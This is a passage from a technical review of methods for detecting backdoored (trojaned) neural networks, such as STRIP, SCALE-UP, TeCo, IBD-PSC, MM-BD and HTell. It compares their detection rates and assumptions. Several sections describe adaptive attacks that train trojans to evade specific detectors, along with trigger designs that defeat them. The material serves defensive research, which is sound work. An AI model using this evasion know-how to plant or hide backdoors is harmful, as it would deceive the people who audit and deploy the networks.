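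Pixel statistics are unlikely to reveal a trigger such as glasses that a person is wearing, because the glasses are part of the original photograph. The frequency detector caught 99.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures that had part of a natural image as their trigger, but Zeng and colleagues had inserted that trigger digitally, which leaves sharp edges.

Pasting tests are more promising, because they measure how an object changes the network's output on other pictures. The trigger glasses should make the network identify many different faces as the same person, which ordinary glasses shouldn't do. SentiNet has had one test with a real object, on video of a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The patch was designed to make an untrojaned network classify the scene as a toaster. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch, but also 9.8% of those without it.

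Defenders reply that a network's internal processing separates triggers from harmless oddities better than appearance does. Le and colleagues even claim that a triggered input's path through the network inherently differs from a clean one's. Internal evidence is preferable because the defender needs to know whether the trojan has fired, which a photograph alone can't show. If an innocent visitor happens to wear the trigger glasses, the network will misidentify them, so rejecting the picture is right even though no one is attacking. A visitor in other unusual glasses, whom the network still recognises, should be let through.

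The experiments support this reply only in part. BaDExpert's AUROC of 0.997 for WaNet, compared with 0.628 for the frequency detector, is strong evidence that a trigger can be hard to see and still have an obvious internal effect. But looking inside the network can also fail, and success depends heavily on what is measured there. Xie and colleagues also tested activation clustering, an older method that groups inputs by their internal activations. It averaged 0.811 but was close to guessing for WaNet (0.472), SIG (0.536) and Blended (0.541). TED, which follows activations through many layers, also came close to guessing on some attacks when it had few clean pictures.

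There is less evidence about rare clean inputs. The main tests of TED++ and BaDExpert took their clean pictures from the same collections as the defender's examples, so they included few cases like the unusual sign or the bandaged face. In the closest test, Le and colleagues removed all the defender's examples of some classes. When the network predicted a missing class, TED++ used the most likely remaining label instead. With 40% of the classes missing, the average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.958 to 0.869 on German signs. On TinyImageNet, with only two examples per remaining class, it rose from 0.810 to 0.875, which they attribute to less noise in the ranks. So on the two smaller sets, internal evidence was less reliable when clean inputs were unfamiliar, but still useful. BaDExpert could have a similar weakness, because an unfamiliar clean picture may lower M′'s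 confidence and therefore its score.

Internal evidence also doesn't show whether a trigger was planted or accidental. Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert on "natural" triggers, patterns that an untrojaned network had learned by chance to associate with a label during ordinary training. These patterns changed the prediction 99.2% of the time, and the detector separated inputs containing them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.923. Rejecting those inputs would prevent mistakes, but flagging them would not show that anyone had tampered with the network.

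## Flagging inputs whose prediction resists disturbance

Some triggers survive changes that would alter the label of a clean input. In the ShrinkPad experiments, random noise badly harmed object recognition but never stopped the patch trigger. Noise could still have helped to detect that trigger, because when a heavily disturbed input keeps its label, something other than the picture's ordinary content may be determining the label.

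These defences assume that a trigger dominates the model's decision. ShrinkPad and blurring assume instead that a small change breaks the trigger. Both assumptions can hold for the same trigger. Noise leaves a corner patch in place, so the trojan still fires, but moving the patch often stops it.

Different triggers survive different disturbances. Nguyen and Tran used a 3×3 filter to smooth CIFAR-10 images carrying their input-specific squiggle triggers. The filter cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, but attack success was still 99.6%. Blending the images with other photographs disabled the trojan because the squiggle no longer matched the image. A detector of this kind therefore needs a disturbance that changes the predicted labels of clean inputs but leaves the trigger working.

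### Blending pictures and measuring entropy

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use other pictures as the disturbance. Their detector has four steps:

1. Draw N clean pictures at random and blend each one with the input, like a double exposure.
2. Run the N blends through the network and calculate the entropy of each prediction.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

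Entropy measures, in bits, how undecided a prediction is. If the network gives label i the probability yᵢ, the entropy for blend n is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

and the input's score is H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability. With ten labels it can reach log₂ 10, or about 3.32, when all of them are equally likely.

Suppose the input is a clean handwritten 8 and the defender blends it with a 5. The network might give four digits the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.4·1.32 + 0.3·1.74 + 0.2·2.32 + 0.1·3.32, or about 1.85 bits. If the 8 carries a trigger whose target label is 7, the network might instead give 7 a probability of 0.97 and one other digit 0.03, which have an entropy of about 0.19 bits.

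STRIP needs the network's probabilities and some clean pictures, but not the weights or correct labels. To set the threshold, the defender calculates H for each clean picture, then takes the mean and standard deviation. Gao and colleagues assume these scores are normally distributed, so about 1% of them should fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 network the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, and the threshold for 1% false positives was 0.28 bits. In a digit network the mean was 0.196, the standard deviation 0.074 and the threshold 0.026. Every network needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.19 bits would be suspicious in the CIFAR-10 network but ordinary in the digit network.

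The formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether different blends get different labels. If ten blends received ten different labels, each with 97% confidence, H would still be about 0.19. The digit network was evidently confident about many blends of clean digits, so H differs little between clean and triggered inputs.

STRIP's miss rate was also highest on digits. Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures, and made 100 blends per picture. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square in the corner. It missed none of the digits covered by a heart shape, and none of the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures or German traffic signs. It also worked on a faint Hello Kitty over the whole picture, a trigger too large for SentiNet's cut-and-paste test.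 The highest triggered score there was 0.0024 bits, only slightly below the lowest clean score of 0.0035.

Some of the triggered images that STRIP misses are harmless. Gao and colleagues examined the ones it had let through and found that most no longer made the network give the target label.

### Triggers that depend on the rest of the picture

Blending adds a second object to the picture, which affects a trojan only if its behaviour depends on which objects are present.

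Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against a source-specific trojan on CIFAR-10. The trigger made the model classify seven kinds of object, such as birds and cats, as horses 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean pictures overlapped. Their distributions still had different shapes, so a defender with a collection of triggered pictures could have told the two groups apart, but a defender normally has none. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers.

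When Nguyen and Tran ran STRIP on their own attack, which uses input-specific triggers, the model's predictions looked as uncertain on blends of triggered pictures as on blends of clean ones. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 0.283 for STRIP against this attack on CIFAR-10. This is worse than guessing, because triggered pictures usually had higher entropy than clean ones.

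However, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, measured 0.962 for the same attack on the same dataset, and they don't discuss the discrepancy. It may have arisen because the triggers in their network worked on more than one picture. When Nguyen and Tran left out the part of training that stops a trigger from working on other pictures, any trigger worked on nearly any picture, and dominance returned. An attack's name is therefore not enough to predict how well STRIP will detect it.

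An all-to-all trojan removes dominance in another way. To turn a 3 into a 4, the network has to recognise the 3 first, so anything that hides the 3 also spoils the attack. Nguyen and Tran's results show that this weakness affects smoothing as well as blending. In their all-to-all network, a 3×3 filter cut attack success from 93.2% to 66.6% and clean accuracy by almost the same amount, from 94.5% to 68.4%.

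*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) compared STRIP with its own method, BNA, on CIFAR-10. STRIP's threshold was set to give 15% false positives, compared with 1% in the 2019 tests. The table gives the percentage detection rates for four of the paper's six triggers.

| Trigger | STRIP, all-to-one | STRIP, all-to-all | BNA, all-to-one | BNA, all-to-all |
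|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three patch | 96.4 | 51.5 | 98.7 | 95.1 |
| Single altered pixel | 85.2 | 31.2 | 98.9 | 92.9 |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 68.0 | 20.9 | 98.7 | 96.8 |
| WaNet's warp | 2.0 | 4.1 | 99.6 | 92.5 |

Flagging 15% of all inputs at random would catch 15% of the triggered ones, so STRIP did much worse than chance against WaNet. The likely reason is that STRIP blends each input with an unwarped picture, which leaves the trigger warp at half strength and probably too different from the original to activate the trojan.

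BNA reverses STRIP's test by flagging an input when its label changes after the defender tries to cancel the trigger's effect. The defender first estimates a trigger for each suspected target label, using a search like that of Neural Cleanse, and adds it to clean pictures. BNA then shifts and rescales activations in a copy of the network, without changing the trained weights, so that the activations for pictures with the trigger match those for clean ones. It flags an input if the original network gives it a suspected target label and the corrected copy gives it a different label.

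BNA's false-positive rate was between 6% and 20% on clean pictures from the suspected target classes. In an all-to-one attack, most clean pictures belong to other classes and rarely go through the check, so the overall rate would be much lower. But BNA needs the model's weights and a usable estimate of the trigger, and Neural Cleanse often fails to find one for overlays.

Gao and colleagues defend STRIP by arguing that it targets the most common kind of trojan, whose trigger works on any input. They argue that an attacker who only wants to change the label of particular inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. This argument is reasonable for input-specific triggers, since Nguyen and Tran's attacker has to compute a new pattern for each photograph. It is weaker for source-specific triggers, since the crooked administrator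 who passes for the chief executive needs only one physical object that works every time.

### Disturbing the picture without adding another

The later image detectors preserve the input's content, so an input-specific trigger stays with the image it was made for. They also drop some of STRIP's other requirements.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, brighten the picture. The ShrinkPad experiments had shown that a brighter trigger worked just as well, and a defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can brighten everything. SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cutting off anything above white. Its score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label,

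SPC(x) = (number of n in S with C(n·x) = C(x)) / |S|,

where C(x) is the network's label for x and S is the set of multipliers. If a clean dog gets the labels dog, dog, cat, frog and frog, its score is 0.4. If a triggered dog gets the label "plane" all five times, its score is 1.

SCALE-UP needs only labels, so it works on services that don't reveal probabilities, and it can run without any clean pictures. Its score is coarse, because five copies allow only six values and so very few useful thresholds. If the defender has some clean pictures from each class, SCALE-UP can adjust for some classes keeping their labels under brightening more often than others. With 100 pictures per class, this adjustment raised the average AUROC over six attacks only from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on TinyImageNet.

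STRIP averaged 0.758 and 0.745 in the same tests. It did slightly better than SCALE-UP against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 (0.989 versus 0.971), but no better than guessing against WaNet (0.475) and ISSBA (0.498), an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each picture. SCALE-UP without clean data scored 0.918 and 0.945 against those two attacks.

Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why triggered pictures keep their predicted label. It assumes that the network acts as a weighted average of training labels, with nearby training pictures counting most, and that the training set has almost as many triggered pictures as clean ones. Real attacks use far fewer triggered pictures, so the support for SCALE-UP comes from its experiments.

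SCALE-UP can flag clean pictures and miss triggered ones because pixel values have a ceiling. Hou and colleagues point out that a clean picture that is mostly black and white hardly changes when SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious. A bright triggered picture can turn almost completely white, which wipes out the trigger. In their CIFAR-10 tests, SCALE-UP scored only 0.672 against WaNet and 0.644 against a Blended overlay.

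Liu and colleagues' TeCo method also uses only labels and needs no clean pictures. It doesn't assume that a trigger survives every disturbance, so the conflict between the two premises affects it less. It applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at severities from 1 to 5. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

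With five corruptions instead of 15, a clean picture might change its label at severities 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered picture might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.45, because its trigger survives three of the corruptions and fails at the lowest severity of the other two. Unlike triggered pictures, clean pictures tend to change label at a similar severity under most corruptions.

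Across seven attacks, five datasets and several kinds of network, TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.943. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary convolutional network, it scored 0.905 against input-specific squiggles and 0.915 against WaNet. Its lowest score, 0.682, was against the plainest trigger, a BadNets patch, in a small vision transformer. TeCo also doesn't fully remove the need for clean data, because the defender still has to choose a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1 for every network and attack, it classified only about 79% of inputs correctly. Each input can require up to 75 extra runs of the network.

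### Scaling the network instead of the picture

Parameters have no ceiling comparable to a white pixel, so Hou and colleagues scale them instead. Their method, IBD-PSC, uses the network's batch normalisation layers. Such a layer brings each activation a to a standard mean and spread, and then applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

b = γ·(a − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last k of these layers. It finds k by starting from the final layer and working backwards until the altered copy misclassifies more than 60% of the defender's clean pictures. It then makes four further copies, each with one more altered layer, and runs the input through all five. The score is

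PSC(x) = (1/5) Σ pᵢ(y′|x),

where y′ is the original network's label for x and pᵢ is the confidence that copy i has in that label. The detector flags the input if the score exceeds 0.9. The original network stays as it was and still answers the user.

IBD-PSC needs white-box access to the model and 100 clean, labelled pictures, but its average AUROC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on German traffic signs and 0.990 on 200 classes of ImageNet. It scored 0.983 against input-specific squiggles on CIFAR-10 and 0.984 against WaNet.

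Hou and colleagues also explain why scaling works. Assuming that activations follow a mixture of normal distributions, they prove that a trojaned network gives the target label to any input once scaling has made the activations large enough. If the target label is "plane", the prediction for a clean image of a dog therefore changes from "dog" to "plane", while an image with the trigger is labelled "plane" both before and after scaling.

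The same argument suggests that the detector should also flag clean pictures of the target class, a problem they do not spell out. If the target label is "plane", a genuine photograph of a plane should keep its label too. Their figures show this happening for some attacks. IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of clean target-class pictures in the WaNet network and 17% to 18% in the Blended and ISSBA networks, but less than 5% in the other five. SCALE-UP did worse, flagging 54% to 94% across all eight. The average AUROC barely reflects this because only a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures belong to the target class. For a door camera, the target class might be the chief executive, who would then sometimes be refused entry.

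### Both premises at once, in speech

In audio, neither the assumption that triggers survive disturbance nor the assumption that they are fragile covers enough triggers. An added tone tends to survive when a defender mixes in another voice, but a trigger made from the echo of a particular room may not. Slightly changing the recording's acoustics easily spoils that echo, and a good speech network should tolerate the change.

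*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) looks for both abnormalities: a triggered recording's label may change too seldom when the recording is mixed with other speech, or too often under mild distortion. The method mixes the recording with other people's speech at three strengths, using five random voices each time, and counts how often the label changes. It also applies 11 mild distortions, including noise, echo, filtering and changes of speed, and notes which of them change the label.

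STEP uses only clean recordings to train two anomaly detectors, one on the results from mixing and the other on the results from distortion. It adds their scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings. This takes 26 runs of the network per recording, and the defender sees only labels.

Wang and colleagues tested STEP and STRIP against seven attacks on a speaker-recognition network. STEP's average AUROC was 0.979, and its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate) was 4.5%. STRIP, which also used the network's probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.904 and an average equal error rate of 13.5%.

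STEP needs both mixing and distortion because each is weaker against some triggers. Against a fixed tone, mixing alone scored 0.998 and distortion alone 0.895. Against a trigger that changes the emotion in the speaker's voice, mixing alone scored 0.566, close to guessing, while distortion alone scored 0.944. The scores were similar for a trigger that adds a room's echo, at 0.581 and 0.940. Combined, the two parts scored at least 0.95 on all three triggers, and better than either part alone.

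The image detectors transferred badly to sound. SCALE-UP scored 0.500 on average, the same as guessing, because the speech network adjusts the volume of each recording before processing it, which cancels the scaling. On a different speaker-verification system without this adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98 against a fixed tone. TeCo averaged 0.228, so it usually ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Whether triggers are more or less consistent than clean content evidently depends on the kind of data as well as the trigger.

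STEP also worked when Wang and colleagues played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them on three phones. It detected every recording that still fooled the network, although there were only 180 recordings in all. When they used a different type of network and switched the task to recognising spoken commands, the AUROC fell to about 0.92.

The table summarises what each detector needs. The last column counts extra runs of a network per input.

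| Detector | What it disturbs | Access | Clean examples | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Picture, by blending | Probabilities | Yes, unlabelled | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Picture, by brightening | Labels | Optional | 5 |
| TeCo | Picture, by 15 corruptions | Labels | None | Up to 75 |
| IBD-PSC | Copies of the network | Weights | 100, labelled | 5 |
| STEP | Sound, by mixing and distortion | Labels | Yes, unlabelled | 26 |

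### Attackers who train for an ordinary response

An attacker who trains the network can also shape how it responds to a disturbance. Gao and colleagues tested this against STRIP by training a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain predictions for blended triggered pictures. The trojan still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered pictures had similar entropies. But the entropies of clean pictures rose above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who measures clean entropies to set the threshold would see that something was wrong with the network.

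That safeguard depends on the attacker not disguising the trojan. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a network whose entropies for clean and triggered inputs were nearly identical, without this telltale rise. The attack still succeeded 95.2% of the time, and clean accuracy was 97.4%, less than two percentage points below a version trained without the disguise.

Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets network to classify brightened pictures containing the trigger correctly, which reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. This training also made the trojan fragile enough that a little random noise stopped it, so a defender could add noise as well. They did not test an attacker who trains against both brightening and noise.

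Evading TeCo reduced attack performance by widely varying amounts. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty so that corruptions affect predictions on triggered and clean pictures similarly. For a BadNets patch, one setting lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.675 but also lowered attack success from 95% to 30%. They conclude that evading TeCo means sacrificing attack performance. Their ISSBA results support this only weakly, because the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time and clean accuracy dropped by only three points. The same attack did not work as well on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

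IBD-PSC has resisted adaptive attacks best so far. Hou and colleagues trained trojaned networks to keep classifying clean pictures correctly when some of their layers were scaled. The defence's AUROC was still at least 0.93 in every test except one, on a WaNet network, where it fell to 0.819. They attribute this to how the defender chooses which layers to scale. The choice depends on the finished network, so the attacker usually trains against a different set of layers from the one the defender later uses.

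Nobody has yet tested STEP in this way. Wang and colleagues argue that evading one of its two parts exposes an attacker to the other, because a trigger that survives distortion has to run through the whole signal, and such a trigger tends to dominate when the defender mixes in another voice. Nguyen and Tran's image trojan suggests that an attacker can sometimes avoid this trade-off. It survived smoothing almost perfectly but stopped working when the image was blended with another, and neither part of STEP would flag a speech trojan with both properties.

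## Looking for a biased distribution of predictions

STRIP uses the entropy of a network's probabilities to assess one perturbed input. A prediction-distribution check instead runs many inputs through the network and counts how often it predicts each label. The predicted labels can be evenly spread even when the network is confident about every input, so the two measures can give different results. A trojan might appear in the counts as one label predicted too often.

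### Label 14

The idea appears at the end of *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017), which shows how to trojan published networks without the original training data. (A different group wrote *Neural Trojans* in the same year.) The attack uses a trigger that strongly excites a chosen neuron inside the network, and retraining ties that neuron to the target label.

Liu and colleagues' main example was a face recogniser. It had 2,622 labels, one for each person, according to their slides for the 2018 NDSS security conference. The trojaned version gave the target label to 95.5% of triggered faces from the original dataset. Its clean accuracy was 75.4%, 2.6 percentage points lower than the original model's.

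As a possible defence, Liu and colleagues suggested collecting a network's wrong predictions and plotting how often each label appears among them. The original face recogniser's errors were spread almost evenly across labels, but in the trojaned version the target, label 14, stood out. Liu and colleagues reported similar patterns in their other trojaned networks, but set no threshold and did not measure detection or false-positive rates.

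Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether the inputs carried triggers. They write only that they collected "all the wrongly predicted results", and they give two reasons for expecting a bias. The first, that a trojaned network will generally be more likely to output the target label, suggests the inputs were clean pictures. The second, that the network makes wrong decisions when the trigger is present, suggests they were triggered ones.

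If the test included triggered pictures, a biased distribution of predictions was almost guaranteed, because a working trojan sends nearly all such pictures to one label. A defender could repeat the test only after the attack had begun, on traffic that already contained the trigger.

The check would be far more useful if it worked on clean pictures alone, because a buyer could then run it on an ordinary labelled test set before installing the network. This is possible in principle, but it is safer to assume that the check needs pictures containing the trigger. The trojan raised the face recogniser's error rate from 22.0% to 24.6%, so roughly a tenth of its errors were new. If these had all gone to label 14, it would have received far more errors than any other label. But the retraining also weakens the target label's other connections so that clean faces don't receive it, and Liu and colleagues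 found that most of the lost accuracy came from borderline cases.

### Turning the plot into a test

The trojaned digit networks in *Neural Trojans* have an average clean accuracy of 97.77%. If a ten-class network with that accuracy receives 10,000 inputs, with all classes equally common, and 0.1% of them carry a trigger that always works, then ten inputs are triggered. On average, one of the ten already belongs to the target class, so the trojan adds nine predictions of the target label.

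Those nine are too few to detect among all the predictions. Each label should come up about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so the trojan moves the count by 0.3 standard deviations.

A defender who knows the true labels can ignore correct predictions and count only the errors. The network makes about 223 ordinary errors, or 22 per label if they are evenly spread, with a standard deviation of √(223 × 0.1 × 0.9), about 4.5. The same nine predictions now raise one label's count by two standard deviations. This is still weak evidence because the defender picks the highest of ten labels, and in a trojan-free network at least one would be that far above average about a fifth of the time.

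If 1% of inputs carry the trigger, the trojan adds 90 predictions of the target label. That is three standard deviations among all predictions and about 20 among the errors. The defender doesn't know which errors the trojan caused, but comparing the target label with the average across all 313 errors still gives an unmistakable excess of about 15 standard deviations.

In general, the size of the signal in standard deviations is

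z = r·n·(1 − 1/K) / √(m·(1/K)·(1 − 1/K)),

where n is the number of inputs, r the share that carry the trigger, K the number of labels and m the number of ordinary predictions in the count. Counting everything makes m equal to n, and counting errors makes it equal to the number of ordinary errors. With 0.1% of inputs triggered, the defender needs about 62,000 labelled inputs to reach five standard deviations, or 2.8 million unlabelled ones.

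Getting the true labels takes a lot of work. Existing labelled test sets don't contain the triggers, so someone has to label 62,000 inputs from live traffic by hand. A person who looks at that many pictures may well notice a yellow sticker on some of the stop signs before the statistical check detects a bias, but they probably wouldn't notice a faint warp.

Having many labels makes the test more sensitive. With 10,000 faces, the trojaned face recogniser would make about 2,460 ordinary errors, which is less than one per label. Ten triggered faces would raise label 14 from about one error to eleven.

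### What the count assumes

The calculation depends mainly on errors being spread evenly across labels, and most classifiers' errors are not. A network that classifies ten kinds of object will mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a lorry. If one label receives 20% of the 223 ordinary errors instead of 10%, its count is five standard deviations above the expected number even without a trojan. The original face recogniser's errors may be nearly uniform partly because it has thousands of labels.

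A defender can correct for this by recording the same network's errors on trusted, labelled pictures, then looking for labels that receive more errors in live traffic. However, if the trojan also biases the network's errors on clean pictures, this baseline will include that bias and the comparison will miss it.

Class frequencies also change, for example when a traffic camera is moved from a town to a motorway, where the signs are different. If one class grows from 10% to 11% of the inputs, its label gains about 100 predictions, slightly more than the trojan added when 1% of inputs were triggered. Counting only wrong predictions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because more dogs in the inputs also means more dogs mistaken for cats.

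Finally, the standard deviations assume that errors are independent. Counting ten video frames of one misread sign as ten errors overstates the evidence, because together they are only one piece of evidence.

### Feeding the network noise

A defender who can't wait for triggered inputs to arrive can test the network with artificial ones. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) added increasingly strong random noise to pictures. The noise had little effect on the label scores of a network without a trojan, but in a trojaned network it made predictions for pictures of every class drift towards the target label, which the researchers call a "sink".

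They explain why the noise has to be strong. Let Z_k(x) be the network's score for label k, g_i the rate at which that score changes with input value i, and σηᵢ the noise added there, where ηᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. For small σ,

Z_k(x + ση) ≈ Z_k(x) + σ Σ gᵢηᵢ.

The added term averages zero, so weak noise makes the scores fluctuate without favouring any label. The network's non-linear response to stronger noise causes the drift towards the target.

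The predictions at the sink are also unusually confident, so Erichson and colleagues measure confidence instead of counting labels. Their titration score is the share of noisy inputs for which the network gives its top label a probability above some threshold. Computing it requires the network's output probabilities, but not its weights or the true labels. Pure noise gave almost the same scores as noisy images, so the defender doesn't need any data either.

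With noise of σ = 10 and a threshold of 0.99, a clean CIFAR-10 network scored 0.6%, and five versions trojaned with a small patch scored between 89.0% and 99.9%. The gap was narrower for a handwritten-digit network, which scored 3.8% when clean and 55% to 95% when trojaned. One type of CIFAR-100 network scored 0.1% without a trojan and 99.9% with a trojan for either of two target labels, but only 36.8% for a third. Each test took less than two seconds, while Erichson and colleagues put the time for Neural Cleanse at about 1.3 hours.

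These results are less conclusive than they look. Each group of trojaned networks was compared with only one clean network, so the experiment doesn't show how much clean networks vary. For each type of network, the researchers also chose the σ at which the clean and trojaned versions differed most, with values ranging from 4 to 100. A buyer with one suspect network couldn't choose σ this way. When the researchers followed a clean network through training, its score rose with the noise in the early stages, so a poorly trained network might look trojaned.

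### The label with the largest margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search for the input that favours each label most strongly, instead of hoping that random noise will reveal the bias. Let g_c(x) be the network's score for label c before it converts scores to probabilities. The maximum margin of c is

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x)],

the largest lead that any possible picture can give c over its closest rival. MM-BD starts from 30 random pictures for each label, adjusts each one step by step to increase the lead, and keeps the best result. The search needs the network's weights but no real pictures, and the winning input needn't resemble anything.

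The target label should have an abnormally large maximum margin, because the network has learned to let a single repeated pattern override everything else in a picture. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose score for label c is just a weighted sum of the pixels, w_c·x. Suppose it classifies every training picture correctly by a margin of at least τ. For a clean picture x of class s, and the same picture with a trigger v added and the target label t,

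w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ  and  w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two gives w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and build an equal lead for the target, so on its own it favours t over s by at least twice the usual margin. This raises the minimum for the target label but sets no maximum for the others, so an unusually large target margin is plausible but not guaranteed.

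To decide whether the largest margin, r_max, is abnormal, MM-BD fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other labels. If H₀(r_max) is the share of that distribution below r_max, and there are K labels, the p-value is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1).

MM-BD reports a trojan if p is below 0.05. The exponent corrects for r_max being the largest of several values, which can be high by chance, like the highest of ten error counts. With ten labels, a margin larger than 99% of the fitted distribution gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, so MM-BD doesn't report a trojan. If the margin is larger than 99.9% of the distribution, p is about 0.009 and MM-BD reports one.

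Wang and colleagues trained 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each of ten attacks. On average, MM-BD detected the trojan and identified the correct target label in 91.3% of these networks, but it also flagged 13.3% of clean networks. Its estimate of what is normal is rough on CIFAR-10 because it has only nine margins to fit. On CIFAR-100, it flagged no clean networks and detected 90% to 100% of the trojans in the three attacks with published comparisons. It also detected all ten networks trojaned with WaNet's warp and eight of ten with input-specific triggers, since triggers that vary in appearance can still push the network towards the same label.

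MM-BD did much worse in later tests by another group. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean networks of many types. Even after they retuned its threshold for each type, it detected 35.1% of the trojaned networks and flagged 19.4% of the clean ones.

The original experiments used mostly one type of network per dataset, but that can't be the whole explanation. The later test found only 25% of patch trojans even on CIFAR-10 networks of the type Wang and colleagues had used. Yu and colleagues suggest that patches of different sizes, colours and positions affect the margins differently. Training settings may also matter.

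### Noise in the last layers

Yu and colleagues' own method, HTell, again uses random noise but skips most of the network. An image classifier has a backbone, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into labels. HTell feeds random lists of numbers directly into the head and averages the probability that each label receives. If the largest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a trojan with that label as its target. In one test with ten labels, where a balanced head would average 0.1 for each, the threshold was 0.179.

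HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 trojaned networks and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that only counts how often each label is the top prediction, which is the closest recent method to the 2017 proposal. It detected 96.5% of the trojans, with 4.9% false positives. A biased distribution of predictions can therefore be a strong sign of a trojan, at least when the input is noise fed in near the end of the network.

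The noise has to be matched to the type of network. For one type, the detection rate was 99.1% with evenly distributed noise and 81.3% with bell-shaped noise. For another, it was 62.5% with evenly distributed noise and 96.8% with bell-shaped noise. Yu and colleagues chose the noise and the thresholds using 85 clean and 485 trojaned networks they had trained. HTell needs no pictures, but unlike MM-BD, it needs a collection of clean and trojaned networks for each new type of network.

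A defender who has the weights may not need to look at predictions. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which compares the final layer's weights with those of known clean networks and runs no inputs. It detected 97.2% of 4,320 trojaned networks and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond each. In the paper's smaller comparison, MM-BD detected 38.7%, with 21.4% false positives. This agrees with the HTell result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two studies share a lead researcher and much of their design.

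### Several targets and narrow triggers

All these methods look for one label that stands out, but an attacker can design a trojan that avoids producing one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a trojan that covered every label at once, with 100% attack success and no loss of accuracy on the original task. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) describes a trojan with an unlimited number of target labels, which the attacker selects through the trigger image. The trojaned network's weights and activations showed no obvious statistical difference from the original's.

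An all-to-all trojan, which has a different target for each class, defeats a simple count of errors by label. If 1% of the 10,000 inputs carry its trigger, each label gains about ten errors and none stands out. The total number of errors still rises from about 223 to 320, an increase of more than six standard deviations, so a defender with true labels would notice a problem.

Counting pairs of true and predicted labels would help. Ten classes give 90 possible wrong pairs, with an average of 2.5 ordinary errors each, and the ten pairs the trojan uses would each have about ten more. The same count would reveal a frequently used source-specific trigger, although the defender would again have to allow for pairs that the network naturally confuses.

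An all-to-all trojan also leaves MM-BD with no ordinary labels for comparison, because every label is a target. Wang and colleagues found that the margins were still abnormally large, and that a threshold taken from clean networks separated trojaned networks from clean ones well. However, the defender then needs clean networks, which MM-BD otherwise does not require. Yu and colleagues similarly adapted HTell by comparing a network's whole profile of responses with the average for clean networks. The adapted version detected 693 of 700 all-to-all trojans and flagged 8 of 210 clean networks.

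MM-BD detects fewer trojans when their triggers are source-specific, but it still detects most of them. On CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 98.0% of trojans when the trigger worked on all classes except the target, and 84.7% when it worked on only one class.

Rarely used triggers are the hardest for checks on live traffic to detect. A corrupt administrator who uses a trigger to pass for the chief executive may need to get through the door only once, and one extra error is undetectable in any count. Noise tests and MM-BD don't have this weakness, because they examine the network whether or not anyone is using the trigger.

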